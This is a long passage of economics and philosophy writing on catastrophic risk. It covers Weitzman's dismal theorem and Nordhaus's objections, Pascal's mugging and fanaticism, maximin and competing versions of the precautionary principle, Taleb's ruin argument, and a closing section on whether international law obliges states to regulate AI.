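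Collecting more data doesn't remove the infinity, because any finite number of observations leaves some doubt about the spread. In Weitzman's model, the less anyone knows about the probability of a disaster, the more the disaster matters. Narayanan and Kapoor draw the opposite conclusion, that unreliable estimates should not guide policy.

### How the floor decides the answer

Real societies do not have infinite willingness to pay, so an economist who uses this model has to stop consumption from getting arbitrarily close to zero. A simple case shows what happens next. Let consumption be equally likely to take any value between a floor *m* and 1, and let marginal utility be 1/*c*². Adding up marginal utility over the range gives

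∫ 1/*c*² d*c* (from *m* to 1) = 1/*m* − 1

This is 99 for a floor of 0.01 and 9,999 for a floor of 0.0001. Dividing by the width of the range gives averages of exactly 100 and 10,000. Lowering the floor adds outcomes with a combined probability of about 1%, but makes the average a hundred times larger.

Weitzman set his own floor on consumption by extending the value of a statistical life to a whole society. He expressed the value of avoiding ruin as a multiple of yearly consumption, then calculated the lowest level of consumption consistent with that multiple. He thought the multiple was roughly 100 for an individual life and assumed it was much higher for civilisation or life on Earth, but he could not say how much higher. He calculated that with a multiple of 1,000 and risk aversion of 2, society should pay 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life.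 The other rows below use the same formula.

| Value of avoiding ruin, in years of consumption | Floor, as a share of present consumption | Most that society should pay to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 98% |

The probability is the same in every row, so the whole difference comes from the floor, which no one has measured. If the floor were fixed, enough observations would eventually make outcomes near it too unlikely to matter. But for any given amount of data, a critic can propose a floor low enough that outcomes near it dominate the calculation again.

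### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that Weitzman had made an important point about the choice of probability distributions, but concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which are not met in a wide range of uncertain situations. He developed the criticism in a discussion draft a year later.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, explains when extreme outcomes dominate a decision. Suppose a town bans building within 100 metres of a fault, based on the worst earthquake it expects in a century, and then repeats the analysis for rarer and larger earthquakes. Often the distance hardly changes, or it grows and then levels off. Under the dismal theorem it grows without limit, from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000, so no best policy exists.

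Nordhaus argues that this happens only if the tail is very fat and marginal utility also rises without limit, and he finds unlimited marginal utility absurd. If zero consumption is infinitely bad and deflecting a killer asteroid would cost $10 trillion, the world should spend a large part of its income on deflecting it even when the chance of an impact is 1 in 10^1,000,000. He thinks societies in fact tolerate a tiny chance of extinction when preventing it would be ruinously expensive.

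Nordhaus also tried to measure how fat the tail is, using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half occurred in 1.1% of his observations. Larger falls were rarer, roughly in line with a power law. If the exponent is 3, the chance that output drops to half of some low level is an eighth of the chance that it drops to that level. He calculated that, with an exponent of 3, the theorem would apply only if relative risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find.

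This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nordhaus seems to get the critical level of risk aversion wrong by one, because the exponents he estimated describe cumulative frequencies, and for those the critical level equals the exponent. For the most severe falls he estimated exponents between 2.3 and 2.4, only slightly above the risk aversion of 2 that Weitzman assumed. The falls were also national, and the affected countries could usually still trade with a functioning world or get help from it. A worldwide collapse might be worse in ways that records of national falls would not show.

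Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about the climate evidence. Weitzman had averaged the upper ends of the estimates in 22 studies and, after adding a rough allowance for further releases of greenhouse gases, put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5%. Nordhaus objected that averaging the extremes of separate studies overstates the risk, because a small, noisy study counts as much as a large, precise one. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that most of the studies used different models, so analysts can't treat them as repeated measurements of one thing. He added that he would still find the risk disturbing if it were only 2%.

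The most important objection is that the theorem does not model any policy. It gives the value of an extra unit of consumption that is guaranteed in every outcome, and few precautions guarantee that. Nordhaus points out that if nobody could stop the worst asteroids, the damage they would do would have no bearing on how much to spend on asteroid defence.

An unreliable precaution can look worse once marginal utility has no limit. Suppose the catastrophe in the example table reduces consumption by 97.99 instead of 80. A society whose precaution fails then has 0.01 left, while one that waited has 2.01. With relative risk aversion of 2, that difference outweighs everything else in the table, so the society should wait. Unlimited marginal utility makes a guaranteed unit of consumption priceless, but it also means that a society can lose a great deal of utility by spending a unit it might need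 after a failure.

### What survives of the theorem

Weitzman replied that his argument holds without the infinity. Capping utility or cutting off the tail removes it but leaves a very large number that depends on exactly where the cap or cut is. He also noted that Nordhaus's own climate model uses the utility function Nordhaus was criticising.

Weitzman agreed that a fat tail is not enough by itself. In a damage formula from Nordhaus's model, 10°C of warming reduces world output by 19%, though Nordhaus never meant the formula for such high temperatures. Weitzman calculated that if the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, that much damage leaves output at 44 times its present level instead of 55 times. A model with this formula will make extreme warming seem unimportant almost regardless of its probability. Nordhaus derived an upper limit on warming from ice cores, about 12°C for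 each doubling of carbon dioxide. Such a limit would not settle the matter either, because nobody knows how much damage 12°C would do.

In 2011, Robert Pindyck also rejected unlimited marginal utility. He argued that if marginal utility has a limit, the expected value is finite however fat the tail is, and a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. In his view, policy should depend on whether a catastrophe is likely enough and bad enough, which the shape of the tail doesn't determine.

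In a 2013 paper on welfare and catastrophic climate risks, Antony Millner thought that objections about missing policies and thin tails applied only to Weitzman's original model, and that economists could extend the model to meet them. He found the objection to the utility function much stronger, but accepting it means deciding how bad a catastrophe is for a society. He showed that some plausible ways of combining people's interests make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even when it is finitely bad for each person. Judging how bad a catastrophe is becomes especially hard when it changes how many people will exist, a case the usual welfare functions handle poorly.

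Nordhaus seems right that the theorem cannot justify any particular amount of spending, but Weitzman also seems right that a cost-benefit analysis can be reassuring only because of an unexamined assumption about the worst outcomes. Weitzman advised economists to repeat their calculations with many different assumptions about extremes, trust the conclusions that hold up, and tell politicians when none do. He compared the situation to the Cuban missile crisis, when people were right to worry about war even though nobody could calculate its probability and it did not happen.

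Weitzman also resisted applying the theorem equally to every imagined disaster. He listed several with similar worst cases, including pandemics, nuclear proliferation and runaway computer systems. Asteroids worried him less than climate change because astronomers know much about how often they strike. He relied on a general argument for genetically modified crops, that countless mutations have already undergone natural selection and few can take over an ecosystem.

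### Pascal's mugging

Rendall describes Weitzman's reasoning as a form of Pascal's wager. The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should try to believe in God even if God probably does not exist, because the possible reward is infinite and they give up little by trying.

Infinite stakes do little to help people choose between actions, because any chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value, and almost every action carries some such chance. The philosopher Alan Hájek gives the example of someone who ignores Pascal's wager and goes for a hamburger. That person might still end up believing in God, so getting the hamburger has infinite expected value too. Rendall makes the same point about climate policy. A government that burned as much fossil fuel as possible might cause a catastrophe, or it might provoke voters into electing a Green government that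 prevents one. If the catastrophe were infinitely bad, burning fossil fuels and cutting their use would both have infinite expected benefits and costs. Rendall concludes that the comparison works only if the loss is enormous but finite, so that the probabilities still matter.

Enormous finite stakes also cause difficulties. In 2007 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described a problem he called Pascal's mugging, and in 2009 Nick Bostrom published a version in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun claims to have magical powers. He offers his victim an immense reward tomorrow in exchange for the victim's wallet today. Suppose the victim thinks there is one chance in a quadrillion (10¹⁵) that the mugger will deliver. If the mugger promises 10¹⁸ extra days of happy life, the offer is worth 1,000 days on average, so someone who maximises expected value should hand over the wallet. If the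 victim is more sceptical, the mugger can promise a larger reward.

The victim might reply that bigger promises are less believable. That is surely true up to a point, but it protects the victim only if their confidence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, for every promise the mugger might make. It is hard to see what evidence would justify that.

### The case for fanaticism

Philosophers call a view fanatical if it ranks some tiny chance of a sufficiently large benefit above any modest benefit that is certain. Most people treat fanaticism as a reason to reject a view, but Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* that the alternatives are worse.

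Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas illustrate the difficulty with a person who is about to die and holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The person can exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years, with a 99.9% chance of working. They can then exchange that ticket for one that gives a hundred years, with 99.9% of the previous chance, and so on. Each exchange seems good because it multiplies the reward by ten and barely reduces the odds. But after 50,000 exchanges, the ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years and has only about two chances in 10²² of working, so the person will almost certainly die at once.

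Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of choice has one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, implying that one should make the whole series of exchanges. It may be timid, at some point ruling out even a slightly lower chance of a reward, however much larger the reward becomes. Or it may be inconsistent, ranking each ticket above the one before but the last below the first.

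Wilkinson also argues that someone who rejects fanaticism may have to let their choices depend on events they cannot affect, such as how well life went in ancient Egypt, because those events change the total amount of good in the world and so how much a further gain counts. They may even refuse a tiny chance of a huge gain while knowing that they would accept it whatever they learned about ancient Egypt. Wilkinson finds this stranger than fanaticism. Others will take it as a reason to doubt that the total amount of good should guide choices at all.

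### Putting a limit on utility

The simplest defence against the mugger is to hold that there is a limit to how good or bad an outcome can be. Once the value of what he promises is close to that limit, promising more adds almost no value, so the victim can refuse to hand over the wallet.

The drawback of limiting losses is timidity. Suppose the deaths of ten billion people already count as half of the worst possible loss. Then no catastrophe can be more than twice as bad, and a government should prefer removing a 1% risk of ten billion deaths to removing a 0.4% risk of a trillion deaths, even though the second risk is forty times greater in expected deaths. The limit also has the same weakness as Weitzman's floor, since someone has to choose it and the choice can determine the policy. It at least makes that judgement explicit, unlike an uncapped calculation.

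### Ignoring small probabilities

Another defence leaves the stakes unchanged and treats sufficiently small probabilities as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon set the cutoff at one in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The philosopher Bradley Monton has defended a modern version, with a much lower cutoff, as a way to avoid Pascal's mugging.

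Weitzman considered such cutoffs arbitrary, and whether a risk falls below one can depend on the period chosen. Chevalier estimated the yearly risk that an asteroid destroys a large part of the United States at 2.4 in a million, well below Buffon's cutoff. Over a century the risk is about 2.4 in 10,000, which is above it. A government using this cutoff would ignore asteroids if it planned one year at a time but defend against them if it planned for a century.

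The philosopher Petra Kosonen has shown that people who ignore small probabilities are also vulnerable to money pumps, series of trades that each seem acceptable but together leave them worse off. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a scientific warning next year, and that a warning would mean a 5% chance of a hazard that the precaution from the example table stops. Today, the chance of both the warning and the hazard is 0.5%. A society that ignores chances under 1% will see only costs in buying the precaution after a warning, so it will pay a small fee now to forbid the purchase. If the warning comes, the chance of the hazard will be 5%, and the society will pay another fee to lift the ban. If no warning comes, it will have paid the first fee for nothing.

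A government could avoid this loss by sticking to its original plan, but then it would have to ignore a 5% risk of catastrophe after its own scientists had warned about it.

### Requiring credible threats

A cutoff can be qualitative. The precautionary principle calls for action against serious threats before the science is settled, but writers on the principle often require that a threat be realistic. *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (Hopster 2021) examines how to apply this minimal-probability condition.

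Many defenders of the principle hold that the worse a possible catastrophe is, the less evidence should be needed to justify acting against it. On its own, this rule would mean giving in to the mugger. Hopster therefore puts the minimal condition first, so that the size of the harm matters only once there is adequate evidence that the harm is possible. His example is the fear that 5G mobile networks will damage people's health. The feared harm is very large, but the claim fails the minimal condition because it has no credible scientific basis.

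For climate risks, Hopster suggests asking whether scientists understand the mechanism, whether independent lines of evidence agree, how many qualified experts accept the conclusion, whether the system is prone to surprises, and whether anything similar has happened before. The collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet scores well on these criteria even though its probability is very uncertain, whereas the mugger's claim to magical powers fails all of them.

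The philosophers J. Adam Carter and Martin Peterson have asked how to allow for evidence that may itself be unreliable. Hopster would multiply the probability that a model gives for an outcome by the probability that the model is right. If a model puts the chance of collapse at 10% and scientists are 50% confident in the model, the result is 5%. But this assumes that collapse is impossible if the model is wrong. When the estimated probability is very small, the chance of disaster if the model is wrong can matter more than the estimate. If a safety study puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, and there is one chance in a thousand that the study contains a serious mistake, most of the real risk probably comes from the possibility of that mistake.

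The credibility test seems the most practical of the three defences, because officials can argue about mechanisms and evidence without first agreeing on a limit to utility. But it is a threshold, so a threat that narrowly fails it gets no weight. It also screens threats more strictly than precautions. Hopster asks for some grounds to think that a precaution would help, but a precaution can meet that requirement and still barely lower the probability of catastrophe.

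### Which insurance arguments are exposed

The insurance argument does not have to be fanatical, because it can work without multiplying a tiny probability by an astronomical number. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk to people alive today, which he values by what each of them would pay to lower their own chance of dying. A limit on utility would not affect the calculation if it were high enough to leave room for ordinary human lives, and a 1% risk is far above any cutoff for ignoring small probabilities that philosophers have seriously proposed.

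A policy's reduction in risk can be much smaller than the risk itself. Spending $100 billion a year, as Jones suggests, breaks even if each year's spending lowers the probability of extinction by about 3 in 100,000, which is below Buffon's cutoff. But the safer car design used earlier to explain the value of a statistical life reduced each driver's risk by only 1 in 100,000. A cutoff high enough to exclude Jones's programme would also exclude much of road safety.

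When the probability is minute, arguments based on the number of future people can depend heavily on the decision rule. Take a programme that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. For the eight billion people now alive, this prevents 0.008 expected deaths, worth $80,000 at $10 million per life. If the programme also protects 10¹⁶ future people, it saves 10,000 expected lives, worth $100 billion. If the loss of the future could count for at most a hundred times the deaths of everyone now living, the programme would be worth only about $8 million. Under a rule that ignores probabilities below one in a billion, it would be worth nothing.

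Counting future people is harmless when a precaution's benefits to people alive today already exceed its cost, which Shulman and Thornley think is true of many precautions. But an advocate who begins with a 1% risk of extinction may end up asking for money to change that risk by one part in a trillion. If the programme costs $80,000 or more, benefits to people alive today don't justify it, and the case for it depends on at least some of the reasoning that would lead someone to give the mugger their wallet.

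## Preparing for the worst case and the precautionary principle

Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it does not use probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the rule in the 1940s for drawing conclusions from data. He stated it in terms of losses, a form statisticians call minimax. The rule requires only a ranking of outcomes, not a measure of how much worse one is than another.

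Maximin can rule out a precaution, even though some philosophers have used it to turn the precautionary principle into an exact rule. It supports only precautions that improve the worst outcome, and the one in the example table makes the worst outcome worse.

### Maximin in the example

If the precaution is certain to work, the third row of the table no longer applies. Precaution then leaves 98 whatever happens, while Wait could leave 20, so Precaution is the maximin choice. This would be true at any price below 80, even if the chance of a hazard were one in a billion.

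With the third row restored, maximin picks Wait, because the worst outcome of waiting is 20 and the worst outcome of taking the precaution is 18. It would still pick Wait if the precaution cost only 0.01, because a society that bought it could end up with 19.99. A more reliable precaution would not change the choice either, because even one that stops 999 hazards in 1,000 fails in the worst case.

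This might look like a result of too much pessimism. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a rule that mixes an option's worst and best outcomes, giving the worst a weight of α, between 0 and 1, and the best the remaining weight:

Precaution: 18α + 98(1 − α) = 98 − 80α

Wait: 20α + 100(1 − α) = 100 − 80α

Wait scores 2 more than Precaution at every weight, so a complete optimist and a complete pessimist would both decline the precaution. Precaution does better only in the middle row, where it leaves 98 instead of 20. This advantage doesn't affect the scores because Hurwicz's rule uses only each option's best and worst outcomes, and 98 is already the best outcome of Precaution and 20 the worst of Wait. Farber weighed climate outcomes in the same way but assumed that paying would remove the risk. If the precaution is certain to work, the rule selects it whenever α is above 0.025.

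Maximin is much more favorable to measures that limit damage. Suppose that for the same price of 2 the society could build shelters, which would not prevent catastrophes but would cut the loss in any catastrophe from 80 to 70.

| Measure costing 2 | Worst outcome with it | Worst outcome of waiting | Maximin | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precaution that never fails | 98 | 20 | Buy | 2.5% |
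| Precaution that may fail | 18 | 20 | Wait | 2.5% |
| Shelters | 28 | 20 | Buy | 20% |

On expected value, the shelters are worth buying only if the chance of catastrophe is above 20%, whereas the fallible precaution is worth buying if its chance of averting a loss is above 2.5%. If the chance of a stoppable hazard were 10% and the chance of an unstoppable one 1%, the precaution would be well worth buying and the shelters would not. A policymaker following maximin would still buy the shelters and reject the precaution.

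The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson accepts this sort of result. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes his example of a lake that is dying for reasons nobody fully understands. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, but the lake might also recover by itself or die anyway, and the chemical would do some harm to animals that drink the water. If the death of the lake counts as −12 and the harm to the animals as −5, the worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it. Maximin therefore recommends doing nothing. Hansson calls this the precautionary choice because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst case above all.

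Hansson's usage is consistent but nearly the opposite of what people mean when they urge governments to pay now in case of disaster, since those people want the iron acetate. Harry Clarke and other economists who shared that aim saw that minimax rejects precautions that might fail, so they turned to minimax regret instead.

Whether maximin supports a policy depends on what the policy does in the worst case. Lower greenhouse gas concentrations mean less warming however sensitive the climate turns out to be, so emissions cuts, like the shelters, can reduce harm in the worst case. Maximin favours them if the damage they prevent in that case exceeds their cost. Safety research on advanced AI is closer to the precaution in the table, because if it fails and AI kills everyone, the money spent on it has prevented no harm. Someone using maximin would prefer that nobody built the AI, and would have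 no reason to pay for a safer version that might still kill everyone.

### Three versions of the principle

The precautionary principle appears in many laws and treaties, but the wordings commit governments to quite different things. The best-known version is in the Rio Declaration, which a United Nations conference on the environment adopted in 1992. Under it, governments may not put off cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage merely because the science is unsettled.

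The Rio wording does little more than forbid officials from citing scientific uncertainty as a reason to do nothing. They may still decline the precaution in the example, because its expected benefit of 0.8 is less than its price of 2. Someone who maximises expected value already accepts the Rio wording, since that calculation gives weight even to a 1% chance of disaster.

A more demanding version of the precautionary principle places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists set it out in 1998 at a meeting at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement also requires precautionary measures even when cause and effect are not fully established, and calls for an open, democratic process that examines every alternative, including no action.

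How strict the precautionary principle is depends on the standard of proof. Nobody can prove that a new technology will never cause a disaster, so demanding certainty amounts to a ban, while demanding reasonable evidence of safety might delay a product by a year. It also depends on what counts as the activity that must be proven safe. In Hansson's example, the person who wants to treat the lake and the person who objects could each ask the other for proof.

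The principle can also serve as a rule for choosing what to do once the evidence has been gathered. Maximin is the most exact candidate. The philosopher David Resnik offers a looser one, that people should take reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats. He counts a measure as reasonable if, among other things, it is effective, proportionate to the threat and cost-effective. Hardly anyone could object to this rule, but two officials who accept it could still disagree about whether to spend 2 on the precaution.

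Some philosophers apply the precautionary principle to the beliefs that inform a choice. Hans Jonas recommended giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Critics reply that this would distort people's beliefs about the world. Defenders answer that regulators aim to avoid harm, so they can reasonably use different standards of evidence from scientists. But regulators risk counting the same caution twice if they raise their estimate of a disaster's probability and then apply a cautious decision rule to that estimate.

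Much of the dispute over the precautionary principle comes from people switching between versions of it. For example, a critic does not refute the Rio Declaration by showing that maximin gives absurd advice. Nearly every government signed the Declaration, but advocates cannot infer from this that developers must prove their products safe.

### When maximin is reasonable

As a general rule, maximin is hard to defend. The Internet Encyclopedia gives the example of one option that yields 7 or 6 and another that yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first to avoid losing a single unit in the bad case. The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue for protecting the worst-off members of society, called it an unusual rule that suits only special circumstances. As Sunstein reports them, Rawls named three conditions under which it is plausible:

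- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or is extremely unsure of them.
- The chooser cares very little for anything above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used these conditions to formulate the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle, under which governments should act against the worst case when they are met.

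Gardiner explains the intuition with a choice between two options. Option A will give you $100 or get you shot, and option B will give you $50 or a slap on the wrist. If the probabilities are unknown, B seems clearly right, because the extra $50 matters little and being shot is far worse than a slap on the wrist. Sunstein adds that A might be the better choice if the chance of being shot were one in ten million, so it matters that the probabilities are unknown.

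Gardiner also requires the threat to be realistic, much as Hopster does. Sunstein points out that this is puzzling, because anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has assigned it a very low probability, yet the principle is meant for cases in which nobody can assign probabilities. He suggests that people can sometimes know that a probability is trivial without knowing much else about it.

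The example works because B guarantees something acceptable. Suppose instead that B pays $50 and probably stops the shooting, but if it fails, you get both the slap and the bullet. Maximin then favours A. The example table has the same structure. Its options guarantee only 18 or 20, and the society could hardly accept either, so Gardiner's principle does not apply. If the precaution never failed, the principle would apply very well, because the society would be certain of keeping 98 and would give up only a possible gain of 2, which it might hardly miss.

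Gardiner mentions buying insurance as an everyday case that fits his principle. Ordinary insurance does fit, because it pays compensation that makes the worst outcome less bad. But most precautions against technological catastrophe are self-protection, which does not fit because it makes the worst outcome less likely without making it less bad.

He also argues that climate change meets the conditions, because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the harm from warming may be catastrophic, and the costs of stabilising emissions, though large, are manageable for the world economy. The last claim is the weakest, because people can care a good deal about a cost even when it is manageable.

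### Sunstein's objections

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin when probabilities are unknown, starting with the one he finds weakest.

The argument for preparing for the worst case may be trivial. A society that can remove an unknown risk of catastrophe for one dollar should obviously pay it, and Rawls's conditions seem to describe little more than this. Few policy disputes are so easy. Keeping everyone at home indefinitely might eliminate the worst pandemics, and a ban on genetically modified (GM) food would remove its worst risks but also deprive very poor people of cheap nutrition. Defenders can make the principle less trivial by dropping the requirement that the lost gains hardly matter, and Sunstein thinks this is the real issue. But they then have to explain why a society should give up things it values greatly to avoid a disaster of unknown probability.

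In the 1970s, economists also objected to Rawls that maximin makes sense only for people with infinite risk aversion. Sunstein imagines a choice between two options. The first has a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a tiny chance of something terrible. The second has a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second, which hardly anyone would want. Sunstein replies that the objection assumes probabilities that the chooser is supposed to lack. He concedes that it has force when officials know a range of probabilities, such as a 0.02% to 0.05% chance of a terrible outcome.

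His reply shows that someone can use maximin for a reason other than extreme risk aversion, but the resulting choices are the same. A society using maximin would refuse the precaution in the example to protect the 20 that might be left, just as an extremely risk-averse society would.

Friedman raised a deeper objection, that uncertainty does not exist because people's choices always reveal probabilities. Sunstein adds to his earlier reply about his dogs with the example of an urn that holds 250 blue and green balls in unknown proportions. You win $1,000 if you draw a blue ball and lose $1,000 if you draw a green one. You can decide whether to play, but nobody can learn the proportions from your decision. Sunstein also quotes the political theorist Jon Elster, who said that a political scientist could be made to state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody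 would think of acting on the number.

Sunstein takes most seriously the objection that complete uncertainty is rare. If officials can usually defend a range of probabilities, maximin rarely applies in its pure form, and maxmin expected utility is a closer fit. He answers that unusual cases still occur and that we are living with some of them. This defends maximin only for a short list of hazards, and someone has to decide which hazards belong on it. Elster applied maximin to nuclear power in 1983 and dismissed sun, wind and water as merely interesting side options. Sunstein asks what hidden probability judgement lay behind that dismissal. Elster thought he was avoiding probabilities, but he had already used some to decide which alternatives to take seriously.

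### Comparing stakes without probabilities

Sunstein proposes that officials ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions, at least roughly, even when they cannot estimate probabilities. For example, a new technology might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits at best and lose $10 million at worst. Maximin would ban it to avoid that loss. Sunstein would allow it if a loss of that size matters little. In such cases he would even consider the opposite rule, maximax, which picks the option with the best possible outcome.

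To make this comparison, officials must judge roughly how much better or worse the outcomes are, not just rank them. Sunstein admits this may be difficult when the choice is between deaths in a pandemic and enormous spending to control it.

It also depends on probability more than it seems to. If the only possible results are a gain of $2 billion and a loss of $10 million, allowing the technology has a positive expected value unless the chance of the loss is above 99.5%. Officials who allow it have judged that the loss is not practically certain, and they can be confident in that judgement. The society in the example gives up 2 to avoid a loss of 80, so a precaution that surely works has a positive expected value only if the chance of the loss is above 2.5%. It is much less obvious that an unknown probability is above 2.5% than that it is below 99.5%.

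Sunstein's questions also leave out the outcomes between the best and the worst, as Hurwicz's rule does. In the full example table, the two options' worst outcomes differ by 2, and so do their best outcomes. An official who compared only these would think the choice mattered little and would overlook the row in which the precaution saves 78.

Without limits on its use, maximin could use up a whole budget. Sunstein imagines a society facing a number of catastrophic hazards with unknown probabilities and the same number of extremely bad ones with known probabilities of up to 90%. Under maximin, the society would spend heavily on the catastrophic hazards, perhaps leaving nothing for those almost certain to occur. He compares what he thinks a sensible society would do with the results of experiments on dividing income. Most participants chose to maximise average income provided nobody fell below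 a decent minimum, and few chose to maximise the income of the worst-off.

Sunstein's Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, which he developed in the 2000s, follows a similar middle course. In its mildest form it asks only that officials give a very unlikely catastrophe its full expected cost, without ignoring it because it is unlikely. A stronger form adds a margin of safety, so that society pays more than the expected loss. Sunstein reserves something like maximin for catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can assign, and even then he would count the costs of the precaution and any new risks it creates. (A companion principle covers irreversible harm, where the reason for caution is that delay keeps options open.)

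In the example, the mild form recommends waiting because the precaution costs 2 and its expected benefit is 0.8. The stronger form would support buying the precaution if society were willing to pay two and a half times the expected loss averted. Someone would have to choose that multiple, but a precaution that might fail can at least pass the test.

### The argument from ruin

The risk analyst Nassim Taleb and four co-authors propose a much stricter principle in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read et al., 2014). They limit it to ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery, such as human extinction, and hold that no benefit can justify an action that might cause it. A short statement by the New England Complex Systems Institute (NECSI) adds that the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes an action that might cause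 severe global harm, and that they must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

Taleb and colleagues argue that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of ruin as if it were inevitable, partly because small risks accumulate when they are repeated. A gambler who risks everything on a bet with a one in 10,000 chance of ruin will probably survive it, but the reasoning that justified that bet also justifies the next. After 10,000 such bets the chance of ruin is 63%, and after 50,000 it is over 99%.

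The other part concerns the size of the harm, which they measure as the amount of destruction multiplied by how long it lasts. They count ruin as infinite harm because it lasts forever. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which finite benefits cannot offset.

"The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)" (Taleb et al., 2014) reserves the principle for technologies that could cause systemic harm, and so treats differently some technologies that many people fear equally. It recommends ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear power, because the effects of a nuclear accident, though they can be terrible, are mostly local and well studied. It applies the principle to GM crops because modified plants can crossbreed with wild ones and spread irreversibly, and because people eat them everywhere. Traditional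 breeders also changed crops, but gradually and in one place at a time, so a harmful variety tended to die out before it could spread. Vaccines fall outside the principle because the harm they might do is not systemic.

This restriction answers the complaint that precaution leads to paralysis. Someone who crosses the road risks one life without spreading harm to everyone else, so the principle does not apply. Taleb and colleagues also argue convincingly that doubts about climate models are a reason for more caution. If the models are unreliable, warming could be milder or worse than they predict, and the worse outcomes matter more in a system that can collapse.

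The claim about infinite harm is harder to accept, because it has the same problem as Pascal's wager. Almost any action could conceivably contribute to a global disaster. Taleb and colleagues avoid this problem by treating ordinary natural variations as having practically zero probability of ruin, because life has survived trillions of them. That seems sensible, but it is a cutoff for small probabilities and has the same difficulties as all such cutoffs.

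The repetition argument also requires the risk to stay roughly constant. If people learned enough from each exposure to halve the risk of the next, starting from one in 10,000, the total chance of ruin would never exceed one in 5,000. Humanity also faces some natural risk of extinction each year, so with enough time ruin is close to certain whatever governments decide. A new technology can hasten or delay it. The ability to deflect asteroids would delay it, so a government that refused to develop that ability would also be accepting a risk of ruin. Since both developing a technology and refusing it can risk an infinite loss, the government would still have to compare probabilities.

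Taleb and colleagues warn that measures intended to prevent one disaster tend to create others, and they recommend removing the cause of a threat instead of adding something to counteract it. Their principle therefore supports stopping a dangerous activity much more readily than buying a safeguard. Like maximin, it offers little help to a government that cannot stop the activity and has to decide how much to pay for protection.

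Sunstein remarked in 2024 that GM crops and nuclear power now look badly out of date as examples of threats that call for maximin. Taleb and colleagues had already argued that surviving several rounds of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. They are right that a few decades without disaster cannot rule out a very small yearly chance of one. But if experience can count as evidence of safety only after a very long history, new technologies cannot meet the standard of "near-certainty".

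### A constraint on procedure

The economist John Quiggin defends the precautionary principle without relying on maximin or assuming infinite losses. In his account, partly developed with Simon Grant, the principle constrains the procedure for making decisions. It is needed because every formal analysis omits some consequences that analysts haven't thought of. When they understand an option well, these omissions probably won't change the result much. But when an option disturbs a complex system in a new way, surprises are more likely to be bad than good, so an analysis that leaves them out will make the option look better than it is.

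Quiggin therefore asks decision makers to favour options whose consequences they understand, and to hold any analysis that recommends a poorly understood option to a higher standard. They can then maximise expected value among the options that pass this test. This approach is useful for handling ignorance, which the other rules mostly cannot do.

Its weakness is that it relies on surprises being mostly bad. That is plausible for ecosystems, which people depend on and which took a very long time to reach their present state. It is less clearly true of technologies, since many inventions turned out to have uses nobody foresaw. The constraint also applies to precautions, so a government that knew little about how a safeguard would affect a complex system would have to be wary of the safeguard as well as the hazard.

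### Does international law require precaution on AI?

In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the legal scholars Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that precaution is a general principle of international law, and that together with the human right to life it obliges states to regulate AI because AI might cause human extinction. They claim only that experts disagree about this risk and that proof may come too late, not that extinction is likely. They quote a diplomat from Vanuatu who said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" when telling climate negotiators in 1991 that small island states could not wait for conclusive evidence.

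Some strong legal authorities support a duty to act. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea linked precaution to the general duty of due diligence, which it applied wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks". In 2024 the tribunal said that countries must take a precautionary approach to marine pollution from greenhouse gases. The European Court of Human Rights relied on the principle in 2009 when it held that Romania had violated its citizens' rights by failing to assess an industrial hazard properly.

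Extending this to AI takes two further steps, both open to dispute. The law-of-the-sea rulings concern the environment. Treaties on chemicals and food safety also use precaution, but some scholars think the general principle covers only environmental harm. In 2006, a World Trade Organization panel observed that no international court had yet recognised the principle as general or customary law.

The other step is from allowing precaution to requiring it. Courts have often used precaution to excuse restrictions that states had already chosen to impose. For example, in a case about asbestos, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body held that a government may in good faith follow a minority of qualified scientists. On that reading, a state may restrict AI without breaking its trade commitments, but is not required to.

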